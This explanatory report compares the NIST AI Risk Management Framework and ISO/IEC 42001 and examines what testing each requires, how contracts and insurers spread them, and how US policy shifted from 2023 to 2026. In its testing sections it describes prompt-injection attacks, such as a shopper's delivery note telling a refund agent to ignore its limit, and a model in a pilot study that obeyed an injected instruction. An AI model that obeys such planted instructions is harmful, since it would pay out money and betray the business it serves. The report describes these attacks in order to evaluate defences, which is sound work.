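# Voluntary AI risk frameworks and the market channels that spread them

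## The frameworks and how a firm adopts one

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 42001 are general documents on managing the risks of the AI systems an organisation builds, sells or uses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, published the AI RMF in January 2023. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Governments do not generally require firms to use either one, but a firm may adopt them because someone it does business with wants it to.

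A market channel is a commercial relationship through which one firm can lead another to adopt a framework. These channels matter more when government backing is unsteady, as it was in the United States between 2023 and 2026. What they pass on also matters, because a firm can have a full set of AI policies without ever having done model evaluation, which means testing what its model can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold. A customer who asks for "AI governance" may therefore not get any model evaluation.

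The differences are easier to see with an example, an invented vendor with 60 employees that sells a customer-service agent. The agent is a program that answers shoppers' questions, looks up their orders and issues small refunds. It runs on a model that a large AI company trained, and the vendor pays that company for access. The AI company is the developer, the firm that trains a model, and the vendor is a deployer, a firm that uses a model in a product.

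### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress called for an AI risk management framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST spent about 18 months writing it with companies and public bodies, held three workshops, took comments on two drafts and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is free, and NIST meant it for organisations of any size in any industry. It uses "risk" in the usual technical sense of how likely an event is combined with how bad it would be.

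The aim is trustworthy AI, which NIST breaks into seven characteristics: validity and reliability, meaning that the system does its intended job and keeps doing it; safety; security and resilience, so that it withstands attacks and recovers from failures; accountability and transparency, so that people who deal with it can find out about it; explainability and interpretability, so that they can see how and why it reached a result; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes controlling harmful bias. A system must be valid to be trustworthy, so an agent that gives shoppers wrong answers about their orders is untrustworthy however well it guards their addresses. The characteristics can also conflict. Privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and a firm may have to choose between a more accurate model and one it can interpret. NIST leaves the metrics and numerical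 thresholds to human judgement and gives no formula for resolving these conflicts.

The Core, the working part of the document, has four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and each subcategory describes in a sentence or two something a well-run organisation would have in place.

Govern (19 subcategories) concerns the organisation. The example vendor would make an executive accountable for the agent's risks, keep an inventory of the AI systems it runs, train its staff, and plan for a failure of the developer's model. Map (18) concerns a particular system's purpose, its users, the limits of its knowledge, and the people it could hurt. The vendor would record that some shoppers will be angry or confused, that the agent can move money, and that a third party controls the model. After mapping, the firm should know enough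 to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

Measure (22) is the largest function. NIST wants firms to test systems before release and regularly afterwards, though each firm picks its own tests and pass marks. In Manage (13), the firm uses the results to rank the risks, then mitigates, avoids, accepts or transfers each one. Insurance is the familiar way to transfer a risk. The vendor would also need a working way to switch the agent off and a routine for telling customers about errors.

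A firm does not have to do all of this. NIST states that the Core is not a checklist, that some organisations may select among the categories, and that after Govern the functions can come in any order. Two firms can therefore both truthfully say they use the AI RMF when one has worked through 72 subcategories and the other through six. NIST advises organisations to stop development and deployment when a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. But it does not set the level at which risk becomes unacceptable, so in practice the firm usually decides.

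NIST also wrote that using the AI RMF will not by itself supply the incentives that effective risk management needs. Those have to come from an organisation's leadership and perhaps from a change of culture in its industry. So in January 2023 firms had no outside reason to use the framework unless someone other than NIST provided one. The agency also left for later study whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

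NIST adapts the general text to particular settings through profiles, which apply the functions to one use, such as hiring, or to one technology. A profile can also describe a single firm. A Current Profile records how the firm manages AI risk today, a Target Profile records how it wants to manage that risk, and the firm bases its work plan on the gap between them. On 26 July 2024 NIST released the Generative AI Profile (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2024), which covers systems that produce text, images, sound or code. President Biden had asked for it in an executive order.

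The Generative AI Profile covers twelve risk areas. Five concern a system's output: confabulation (false content stated with confidence); dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content; harmful bias or homogenisation; and information integrity (text that blurs fact with fiction or feeds disinformation campaigns). Two concern help for attackers, one with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and the other, called information security, with breaking into computers. Data privacy covers leaks, and intellectual property covers copying. Environmental impacts covers the effects of the computing power that models use. NIST uses "human-AI configuration" for cases where people trust a system too much, refuse to trust it at all, or grow attached to it. The last area, value chain and component integration, covers parts from other suppliers that nobody downstream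 can trace.

For the example vendor, confabulation is the everyday worry, because an agent that invents a refund rule costs money immediately. The value chain is the harder problem because the vendor does not know what data the developer used or how it tested the model. NIST had already warned in 2023 that a developer may not be open about its risk metrics, or may use ones that do not match the deployer's.

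The profile is also dated. NIST confined it to risks for which there was evidence at the time and set aside speculative risks from more advanced systems. Dhiman (2026), a technical programme manager, compares the main governance documents in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* and sees a widening gap between them and agentic AI, the kind of product the vendor sells. In 2026 NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* carried a notice that version 1.0 was under revision, and in April the agency released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

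### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), or ISO/IEC 42001, is the stricter of the two texts. It is 51 pages long and was published on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). It covers a firm's management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews by which the firm runs an area of its work, rather than the firm's product. ISO has long published standards of this type, including ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, and the AI standard copies their structure, including clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions. A software firm that holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate therefore already has internal audits, document control and management reviews that it can extend to AI.

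Clauses 1 to 3 are preliminaries, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. Clause 4 requires the firm to determine its role (whether it builds, sells or uses AI), who has an interest in its AI, and the boundaries of the management system. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning, with a risk assessment, a plan for treating the risks, and an assessment of how the AI could affect individuals and society. Clause 7 covers people, resources and documents, and clause 8 covers carrying out the plans. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audit and management review, and clause 10 requires corrective action when something is wrong, after which the cycle starts again. A firm must implement all of these clauses to be certified, according to *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* from IAPP, a professional association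 for privacy specialists.

Annex A lists 38 controls, under nine control objectives by Dhiman's count. A control is any measure that keeps a risk in check or changes it, from a written procedure to a technical device. The firm draws up a statement of applicability, which names the controls it needs and justifies each one it includes or leaves out. It may add controls of its own. The firm does not have to adopt all 38 controls, but it does have to explain its choices, which is more than NIST asks.

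A firm also has some discretion over scope. If the example vendor limits its management system to the customer-service agent, an auditor will examine the agent but not the AI tool the vendor uses to sort job applications. A customer who sees the certificate without reading its scope could easily think the audit covered both.

The two documents fit together well despite their different origins. ISO/IEC refer readers to the AI RMF for a description of who does what in the life of an AI system, and they let firms use accepted frameworks for the detail of risk management. The vendor could do the clause 6 risk assessment by working through Map and Measure. But Dhiman cautions against the tables, now common among consultants, that match clauses to functions as though one document could replace the other. Those tables hide the fact that NIST's functions follow risk through the life of an AI system,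 while an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines the organisation.

The clearest difference between the frameworks is that an outside body can certify that a firm meets ISO/IEC 42001. A national authority can in turn accredit the certification body, which means checking its competence and approving it. According to KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), a brochure from the accounting firm's Swiss certification arm, the certificate lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits. The cost depends on the firm's size, the number of its sites and AI uses, and how much of a management system it already has. The brochure lists transparent, trustworthy and ethical AI systems among the benefits, but it defines accredited certification more narrowly, as third-party verification of the company's internal management system. The definition is the safer guide because KPMG sells the service.

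ISO and IEC had no AI-specific rules for the bodies that certify firms against the standard until July 2025, when they published ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). On 13 March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved the standard itself, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), as a European standard with no changes to the text. The national standards bodies of 34 countries then had until September to adopt it as their own. The approval makes the standard easier for a European buyer to cite but does not oblige a firm to follow it.

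### Four degrees of adoption

When a firm says it is "aligned" with one of these frameworks, it may mean any of four things, which people often confuse.

Citing a framework is the easiest way to adopt one. The example vendor adds a sentence to its website saying that it respects the principles of the AI RMF. It changes nothing in its work, and a customer would struggle to show that the sentence is false because it commits the vendor to nothing in particular.

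Organising work by a framework is the expensive part of adopting it. The vendor goes through the subcategories, chooses which to address, and assigns each of those an owner and a date. It keeps registers, minutes and test reports as evidence. The vendor may tell nobody about this work, and an outsider learns of the records only by asking.

In a self-attestation, the vendor's chief executive signs a dated statement to a named customer that the firm meets a requirement. No outsider has checked the claim, but the customer may have a legal claim if it is false. The more exact the requirement, the more useful the statement. "We follow the AI RMF" commits the vendor to very little, because NIST leaves so much to each firm's choice. A customer who wants a firmer commitment can list the subcategories that matter to it, or ask for the vendor's Current Profile and hold the vendor to that.

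With certification, an outside body checks the firm and can refuse to certify it. The certificate has a scope and an expiry date. Firms can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to the AI RMF, which is only guidance. A consultant can still review a firm's use of the AI RMF and write a favourable report, but the report's reliability depends on the consultant.

The four don't strictly build on one another. A firm can sign an attestation without having done the work, while another does the work thoroughly, with harder tests than its certified competitor runs, but has no attestation or certificate. Busy purchasing departments can see these documents but not the work behind them, so firms have reason to put money into the documents first.

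### When a voluntary framework becomes a condition

The frameworks are voluntary in the sense that the bodies that wrote them don't force firms to adopt them. NIST has no power to fine the example vendor for ignoring the Measure function, and ISO will not pursue a firm that ignores its standard. Third parties can still demand adoption. A retailer can refuse to buy from any supplier without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and an insurer can refuse to cover such a supplier. The vendor can decline to get certified, but it then loses the sale, and if that retailer brings in a third of its revenue, it has little practical choice.

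Once the demand is in a signed contract, it binds the vendor, and failing to meet it is a breach of contract. How strictly the framework applies then depends on how the clause is written. A buyer can require all 72 subcategories, which NIST never did, or only ask the vendor to tick a box saying it follows the framework. Under clause 4 of the ISO/IEC standard, a firm must identify the requirements of interested parties and decide which of them its management system will address, so a large customer's demands can become part of the system that the auditor examines.

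Dhiman writes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline. That is plausible, but Dhiman compared documents, and a count of actual contracts would be better evidence of how often this happens.

Four kinds of outsider can check the example vendor. A corporate customer, such as a chain of shoe shops, sends a questionnaire before it signs and writes its demands into the contract. A public buyer, such as a city that wants the agent for its parking-permit office, puts its demands in the terms of a tender, where a missing document may end the bid. An insurer asks about AI on the application form and can respond by changing the price or adding an exclusion, which removes a kind of loss from the cover. An auditor checks the management system in stages, but unlike the other three, the auditor is hired and paid by the vendor, often to provide evidence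 the vendor can show one of them. A newer certificate, AIUC-1, connects the auditor to the insurer more directly because it is based on tests of the AI system itself.

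## What the frameworks ask a firm to test

A customer or insurer that requires a firm to follow one of these frameworks gets only as much testing as the framework calls for. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 both call for some testing but leave most of the detail to the firm, including how many tests to run and what counts as a pass.

### The Measure function of the AI RMF

NIST abbreviates test, evaluation, verification and validation as TEVV. Verification checks that a system matches its specification, and validation uses objective evidence to check that the system does the particular job it is intended for. The introduction to Measure calls for rigorous testing, stated uncertainty, comparison with performance benchmarks, and formal reports. The 22 subcategories beneath it are less strict, and most describe a state the firm should reach without specifying how.

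Under Measure 1.1 the firm chooses its metrics, starting with the most significant risks it found under Map. It also documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. Because "will not" is allowed, the example vendor could decide that testing for fraud by shoppers costs too much, write that down, and still satisfy 1.1. NIST's online playbook for the framework is also voluntary, but its chapter *Measure* goes further. It advises firms to justify such omissions, list the metrics they considered and rejected, and define acceptable limits for the system's performance.

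Under Measure 1.3, NIST wants regular assessments to involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors", so a colleague of the developers is enough. At the vendor this could be the head of customer support, who wrote none of the agent's code but answers to the same chief executive and probably wants the product to ship on time. The playbook suggests using a separate testing team and checking whether the testers have the independence, resources and incentives to find problems. NIST also wants the firm to consult users and affected communities, but only as far as the firm's own risk tolerance makes necessary.

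Most of the testing comes under Measure 2. A firm documents its test sets, metrics and tools (2.1), protects any human subjects and makes sure they represent the relevant population (2.2), and monitors the system once it is in use (2.4). It also measures performance "qualitatively or quantitatively" in conditions similar to deployment (2.3). Reading transcripts and judging them good enough is a qualitative measurement, so 2.3 does not require the firm to produce a number. Finally, the firm demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and records the limits on applying that finding to other conditions (2.5).

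The strictest wording is in Measure 2.6, on safety, under which the firm should evaluate the system regularly, demonstrate that it is safe and can fail safely, and show that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". This is a kind of pass mark, but the firm sets its own risk tolerance under Map 1.5. The same agent could therefore pass at a vendor that tolerates one wrong refund in 50 and fail at a vendor that tolerates only one in 5,000.

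The wording of the later subcategories is weaker. For security and resilience (2.7) and for fairness and bias (2.11), the firm evaluates the system and documents the results. For transparency and accountability (2.8) and privacy (2.10), it examines and documents the risks. None of these four subcategories requires a good result. If the vendor finds that its agent refuses refunds more often to shoppers who write imperfect English, and records the finding, it has done what 2.11 describes. Under Manage, it may then decide to accept the risk.

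The other subcategories mostly concern how well a firm measures risk. The firm checks whether its tests work (2.13), tracks risks that have no good metric yet (3.2), lets users report problems and appeal outcomes (3.3), and asks domain experts whether the results make sense where the system is used (4.2).

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

NIST's Generative AI Profile is more concrete. It attaches suggested actions to the subcategories, more than 200 according to Dhiman. Many have little to do with a customer-service agent, because the working group behind the profile concentrated on four topics, one of which was tracing where digital content comes from. Another was pre-deployment testing, which matters much more to the vendor.

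The main addition is red-teaming, a structured attempt to make a system fail. NIST suggests red-teaming against attacks including prompt injection (2.7), in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read. For example, a shopper could write in an order's delivery note that the agent should ignore its refund limit. NIST also suggests red-teaming for leaks of personal and confidential information (2.10) and regular adversarial tests (4.2). A red team can consist of ordinary users, experts, both, or people working with an AI system, which can cost less than people alone. NIST says the quality of the results depends on the team's background and expertise. It sets no minimum number of attempts and no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

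NIST suggests that a firm set minimum performance thresholds and use them when deciding whether to release a system, but it leaves the choice of thresholds to the firm. It also suggests independent evaluations in proportion to the risks. For bias, it names benchmarks, but only as examples. One is Winogender Schemas, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. The vendor would learn very little from a good score about who gets refunds.

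Some of the most useful suggestions concern models from another company. A firm should reassess the risks after fine-tuning a model (training it further on the firm's own data), after connecting it to a searchable source of documents, or when the original tests did not cover the firm's use. The vendor's agent looks up orders and store policies, so the vendor has reason to run its own tests even if the developer tested the model well. The most common case will probably be the developer replacing the model with a newer version. The nearest advice for that case is the general suggestion to monitor pre-trained models as part of regular maintenance. NIST also suggests contract clauses that let a firm evaluate its supplier's processes, which a company of 60 people may struggle to get from a large developer.

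NIST writes in the profile that a model's results on exams designed for humans do not guarantee that it is valid or reliable in the fields those exams cover, that attempts to break a model's safeguards may not assess it systematically, and that small changes in a prompt widen the gap between benchmarks and real use. Under 2.5 it therefore advises firms not to extrapolate from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". This advice is the closest NIST comes to a minimum standard of evidence, but it is one of more than 200 suggested actions, and NIST states that not every action applies to every firm.

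### ISO/IEC 42001

Clause 9.1 of the ISO/IEC standard requires the firm to determine what to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, and when to take measurements and analyse the results. The firm must keep documented evidence and evaluate the performance and effectiveness of its management system.

Clause 9.1 is mandatory, but the firm decides what to measure. The vendor might track the share of staff who have finished AI training, the number of overdue risk reviews and the agent's error rate. Only the error rate is evidence about the agent, and the clause does not require the vendor to track it.

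The impact assessment is also mandatory, and four controls (A.5.2 to A.5.5) cover its process, its documentation, the effects on individuals and groups, and the effects on society. The vendor would write down that a shopper could lose money the store owes them or be unable to reach a human. The assessment is worth doing and may well show the vendor what to test, but it is a reasoned prediction, and the vendor could finish a first version before running the agent.

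The control on testing is A.6.2.4, which covers verification and validation. According to *A.6.2.4*, a guide to the control by the compliance-software company Cyberday, a firm needs documented procedures for verifying and validating its AI systems, and explicit criteria for how and when to use those procedures. In the accompanying guidance, ISO/IEC mention release criteria and acceptable error rates but give no figures. Neighbouring headings, which Standards Australia (2023) lists in the contents of the Australian edition, cover operation and monitoring, event logs, communication of incidents and "external reporting". A buyer could easily misread that last heading, because the control requires the firm to give outsiders a way to report harm to it, not to report its test results to them.

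A firm can also leave out A.6.2.4, like any other Annex A control, if it justifies the omission, for example because its risk assessment found no need for the control. A chain of shoe shops that buys the agent and builds nothing could argue that verification is the vendor's job. The vendor would find the omission harder to justify, since it wrote the agent's instructions and connected the agent to the refund system. Even if it kept the control, it could verify only those parts and treat the model as the developer's responsibility. By reading A.6.2.4 narrowly and choosing convenient measures under 9.1, a certified firm could in principle have very few test results for the AI it runs.

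ISO/IEC require the firm to repeat its risk and impact assessments when something significant changes. In its table matching the two frameworks, NIST pairs these clauses with its own subcategory on periodic review. The vendor judges whether a new version of the developer's model counts as a significant change, and it can repeat the assessments without repeating any tests.

| | AI RMF | Generative AI Profile | ISO/IEC 42001 |
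|---|---|---|---|
| Is a test named? | No | Some, as examples: bias benchmarks and types of attack | No |
| Is a pass mark set? | Only the firm's own risk tolerance | Only the firm's own minimum thresholds | Only the firm's own documented criteria |
| Is an outside tester needed? | No, internal experts who did not build the system are enough | Suggested, in proportion to risk | No, although an outside body audits the management system |
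| Is publication needed? | No | Suggested: regular reports on performance, feedback and improvements | No |
| Is a retest needed after a model change? | Regular testing, with no such trigger | Suggested after fine-tuning or for an untested use | New risk and impact assessments if the change is significant, with no set retest |

### Fifty conversations or six thousand attacks

Suppose there are two versions of the example vendor, with the same agent and the same customers, and both want to follow both frameworks.

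One vendor has its head of customer support read 50 real conversations before each release, which goes ahead if no more than one is bad. The support head also spends an afternoon trying to trick the agent and writes a page about it. The vendor notes in its risk register that it will not measure prompt injection because nobody on staff has the skills.

The vendor that runs 6,000 tests uses a second model to play dishonest shoppers, who hide instructions in order notes, falsely report lost parcels and ask for other people's addresses. The vendor allows at most 30 attacks to succeed. In the first run 240 succeed, so the engineers change the agent and run all the tests again, and 18 succeed. An outside security firm repeats some of the tests, and the vendor reruns all of them whenever the developer changes the model.

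Both firms can truthfully say they use the AI RMF. Both chose metrics and documented what they left out (1.1), involved someone other than the developers (1.3), measured performance in conditions like those of deployment (2.3), documented a security evaluation (2.7), and stayed within the risk tolerance they had set. Both also have the documented procedure and criteria that A.6.2.4 requires and keep the records that clause 9.1 requires. An auditor might object that 50 conversations are too few for an agent that moves money, though that depends on how hard auditors press such points.

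The evidence behind the two sets of papers is very different. An agent that goes wrong in 5% of all conversations would still pass the 50-conversation test about 28% of the time. If it handles 10,000 conversations a month, that is 500 bad ones. The 6,000 attacks show how the agent copes with dishonest shoppers, but very little about how often it misquotes store policy to honest ones. The 50 conversations give some evidence about that, but not much.

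The thorough vendor's records contain 240 failures from its first run, while the other vendor's may contain one. A purchasing officer who compared the two files without asking how each firm had tested could prefer the vendor that tested less thoroughly.

### Why the drafters left the thresholds open

NIST designed its framework from the start to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", and it gives reasons. There is no consensus on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness across different uses of AI. Firms can game a metric, oversimplify it, or come to rely on it in unexpected ways. How much risk is acceptable also depends on the use. A wrong answer about shoe sizes is a nuisance, but the same error rate in an agent that answers questions about medicine doses could kill someone. Some industries already have their own risk criteria, which NIST tells firms to follow. Smaller organisations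 may also face different problems from large ones, so a test suite that a bank could pay for might keep a small vendor out of the market.

Red-teaming results are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past a system's safeguards. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, point out that the rate from one session may not be repeated in the next. They also warn against comparing rates across applications, because the attacks have to suit the application. A banking chatbot, for example, needs attacks about banking. A rule that no more than 1% of attacks may succeed would therefore mean little unless it also specified the attacks, because a vendor could meet it by choosing easier ones.

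*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) argues that an organisation can comply fully with the AI RMF and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital, and that ISO certification shows only that a firm followed the right procedures. It proposes scoring each deployment on five dimensions, including risk and human control, and refusing permission if any score falls below its threshold. Saparning doesn't supply universal thresholds either, and leaves each jurisdiction to set them for each field. Saparning and NIST therefore agree that the right limit depends on the setting, but they disagree about whether a public authority or the firm should choose it. Who chooses the limit seems to me the more important question for a buyer as well.

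There is also some evidence that firms have to add criteria of their own. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (Quintino, Moura and Calegário, 2026) found the main laws and frameworks too abstract for choosing a model for programming work, so the team wrote its own criteria. Some were knock-outs, which exclude a model however well it scores elsewhere. The researchers then ran two models through 20 adversarial scenarios. The open-source model scored 7.13 out of 10 overall but was excluded because it obeyed an injected instruction in one scenario. The commercial model handled 15 of the 20 scenarios without special prompting, but a knock-out criterion on data location remained unresolved. This was a small pilot, and because the researchers chose the criteria and weights themselves, another team could start from the same frameworks and exclude different models.

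The drafters' reasons explain the missing pass marks much better than the missing disclosure. A firm can publish which test it ran, how many times, and with what result before anyone agrees on the right limit. NIST does write that transparency measures should take account of a firm's resources and proprietary information, which is a fair reason to keep the exact attacks secret but a weak one for not telling a customer that the test consisted of 50 conversations.

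### The companion standards on testing

ISO and IEC put some of the missing detail into separate documents. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives more detail on the impact assessment, as Dhiman notes. A series called "Testing of AI" deals more directly with testing. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, circulated as a draft technical specification. It describes ways to verify and validate an AI system, including formal methods (mathematical proofs that software meets its specification), simulation and evaluation, and covers both the AI components and how ordinary software interacts with them.

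That distinction is useful to the vendor. It might use formal methods to prove that the refund code never pays out more than a set amount, whatever the model requests. No comparable proof is likely for what the agent tells shoppers in free conversation, so the vendor would have to evaluate that instead, and make choices about numbers and attacks. The draft offers approaches and guidance, and its scope mentions no pass marks. A firm can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without using the draft, though a customer could require it by contract.

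## How government support changed from 2023 to 2026

A government can support a voluntary framework by publishing it, promoting it to agencies and companies, or giving a legal benefit to firms that follow it. In the United States, NIST kept the AI RMF available from 2023 to 2026 and added new guidance around it. The White House promoted the framework for about 15 months, then stopped and asked NIST to remove parts of it. States provided the legal benefits. Colorado withdrew its benefit before any firm could use it, and Texas put a narrower one into force.

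ISO/IEC 42001 was less exposed because no American agency writes it. Colorado's reversal was the only one of these events that affected it directly.

### The executive order of October 2023

The AI RMF was nine months old when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Biden listed the framework among the steps his administration would build on. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, so it cannot by itself make a private firm adopt anything. Biden told the agencies to use powers they already had.

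NIST had 270 days to write what became the Generative AI Profile, and released it on the last day. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate the AI RMF, "as appropriate", into safety guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and hospitals. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, the national security adviser and the White House budget office were to coordinate agencies' work on mandating them, or "appropriate portions thereof", by regulation or other means. This could have made parts of the voluntary framework binding.

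A power company could therefore have ended up with a legal duty to follow some of the AI RMF. It is hard to say how much, because the agencies could choose which portions to mandate and Biden only encouraged the independent regulators to take part. Even if Homeland Security met its deadline in late April 2024, the work on mandates was due to start producing results only around 23 December, four weeks before Biden left office.

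Biden handled model testing separately, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department was to require red-team test results from companies developing the largest models, at first those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The tests were to follow NIST guidance. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to develop, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself.

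These reports had some parts of a model evaluation requirement, which names a test, a tester, a consequence for failing, and either a pass mark or disclosure of results. Biden's order named topics for testing and required companies to disclose results, but only to the government. It did not require an outside tester or penalize a bad result. Before NIST issued its guidance, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

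### Rescission and the AI Action Plan

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. This ended the plan to mandate parts of the AI RMF for critical infrastructure and removed the order's basis for the red-team reports.

NIST's framework came from an act of Congress and did not depend on Biden's order. The act became law on 1 January 2021, in the last weeks of Trump's first term, according to the notes to the US Code that CustomsMobile reprints. NIST produced the Generative AI Profile because of the order, but it needed no further instruction to keep the profile online and still listed it on the framework's web page in June 2026.

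Promotion also declined in smaller ways. In January 2025, a paragraph on a NIST web page directed readers to a State Department guide on AI and human rights, which applied risk management to the work of governments, companies and civil society groups. By June 2026, the paragraph was gone. This is slight evidence, since it does not show who removed the paragraph or why, but it is consistent with the larger changes.

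The administration set out its own policy on 23 July 2025 in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan recommends that the Commerce Department, through NIST, revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In the same section, which covers free speech, the White House argues that AI bought by the government should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas".

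It is less clear what NIST would have to delete. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in *Trump's Plan for AI* that the AI RMF does not specifically mention misinformation. One category under Govern does call for firms to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risk. The executive summary also warns of harm to "the environment, and the planet" and treats sustainability as part of responsible AI.

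The three topics match the Generative AI Profile much better, since its twelve risk areas include information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. But the White House footnote cited only the 2023 text, so NIST could follow the recommendation literally with a few edits, or read it broadly and rewrite the profile as well. The few edits would not change how the example vendor tests its refund agent, but rewriting the profile might remove its advice on testing for bias, one of the few places where NIST names actual benchmarks.

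The White House still supported some standards and testing. It listed a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards among the reasons why healthcare and other critical sectors were slow to adopt AI, and it wanted NIST to lead work on national standards in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. CSET's summary of the plan also lists NIST guidelines on how federal agencies should evaluate AI, money for places to test it, and government evaluations of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for national security risks. These recommendations address work that the AI RMF leaves to each firm, but they assign tasks to agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

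### A revision still in progress

NIST began the revision but had not finished it by 6 December 2026, more than 16 months after the White House asked for it. NIST's web page carried a notice of the revision in June 2026. In August, the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carried a similar notice, which named the three topics the White House wanted removed and gave no date for a new version. Some websites have announced an "AI RMF 2.0", but NIST's notices contradict them. NIST sends out bulletins even for drafts and workshop reports, so it is unlikely to have replaced its main AI framework without announcing it.

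*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a Wilson Center audit, counted 103 recommendations in the plan and found that by 27 August the administration had completed seven, partly implemented 54 and was still working on nine. The other 33 could not be checked from the public record. The audit's written account does not mention the AI RMF. The delay in revising the framework could mean that NIST is rewriting far more than three topics, since deleting references should not take 16 months when the whole framework took 18. It could also mean that the revision has low priority.

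The wait matters to firms that sign contracts. If the example vendor promises a customer that it will follow "the latest version" of the AI RMF for three years, it is agreeing to follow a text that nobody outside NIST has read. If the contract names version 1.0, the vendor knows what it has agreed to, but the customer may later be holding it to a superseded document.

Meanwhile NIST continued to build on version 1.0. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note, a short paper describing a planned profile on critical infrastructure, and asked for comments before drafting began. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, say the profile will use the trustworthiness characteristics as the AI RMF defines them. The profile is meant to guide operators on which risk management practices to consider, and then help them communicate their requirements to developers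 and others in the supply chain.

Under Biden's 2023 order, which was aimed at the same operators, agencies were to write the AI RMF into guidelines and then look for ways to make them binding. In 2026 NIST instead offered operators terms they could use to set requirements for their own suppliers. If the profile works as intended, a water company would impose those requirements through its contract with a software vendor, and the government would have no further role after publishing the profile.

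The concept note's approach to testing is promising but at an early stage. Sheh and Stanley write that the sector needs "rigorous testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". Their examples include cybersecurity agents with tested guardrails, stability-prediction systems with verifiable performance guarantees, and robots with controllers that fail safely. They also want systems that degrade gradually and warn a human, rather than stopping without notice. The note includes no tests or thresholds, and industry comments could strengthen or weaken the testing provisions in the final profile.

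### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

The Trump administration set up a voluntary framework, separate from the AI RMF, for testing frontier models before release. President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before making them public. On 3 August 2026, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

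In a report for The Next Web the same day, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) wrote that the government gets a 30-day window to preview a frontier model. The administration has classified the benchmarks and their thresholds. The framework document is unclassified, but the White House did not publish it or say when companies would start to use it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

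This framework has the benchmarks and thresholds that the AI RMF lacks, but it is nearly useless for the market channels because retailers cannot read the tests to write them into contracts, and insurers cannot see the results to set premiums. The example vendor would learn at most that its developer had taken part.

A published test of whether a model helps with weapons could show an attacker what to ask, and developers could train their models to do well on it. These are decent reasons to keep the test questions and probably some of the thresholds secret. They are weaker reasons to withhold the procedure, such as who does the testing and what the government does if a model crosses a threshold.

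The Wilson Center lists several evaluations of Chinese models that NIST's testing centre has published. They cover DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and include a preliminary assessment, made jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A vendor choosing between these models could read the government's findings, but the list includes no comparable evaluation of an American model. The Wilson Center also found that the public record does not yet show how agencies use the published evaluations in purchasing or in decisions about critical infrastructure.

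The government can also impose legal restrictions alongside voluntary frameworks. In June 2026 the administration put a temporary export control on a new Anthropic system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. The control limited access for "non-US persons", a category that depends on legal status rather than location. Because it applied to only one product, it gave other firms no general standard to meet.

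### From "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence"

During 2026, federal agencies began to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. NIST's main topic page on the subject, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence* by 30 September 2026. NIST's testing centre began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

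The new term can mislead because most writers use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human, while the agencies now use SI for systems they would earlier have called AI. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, applies it to ordinary banking tasks such as fraud detection and customer service, so the term would also cover the example vendor's refund agent.

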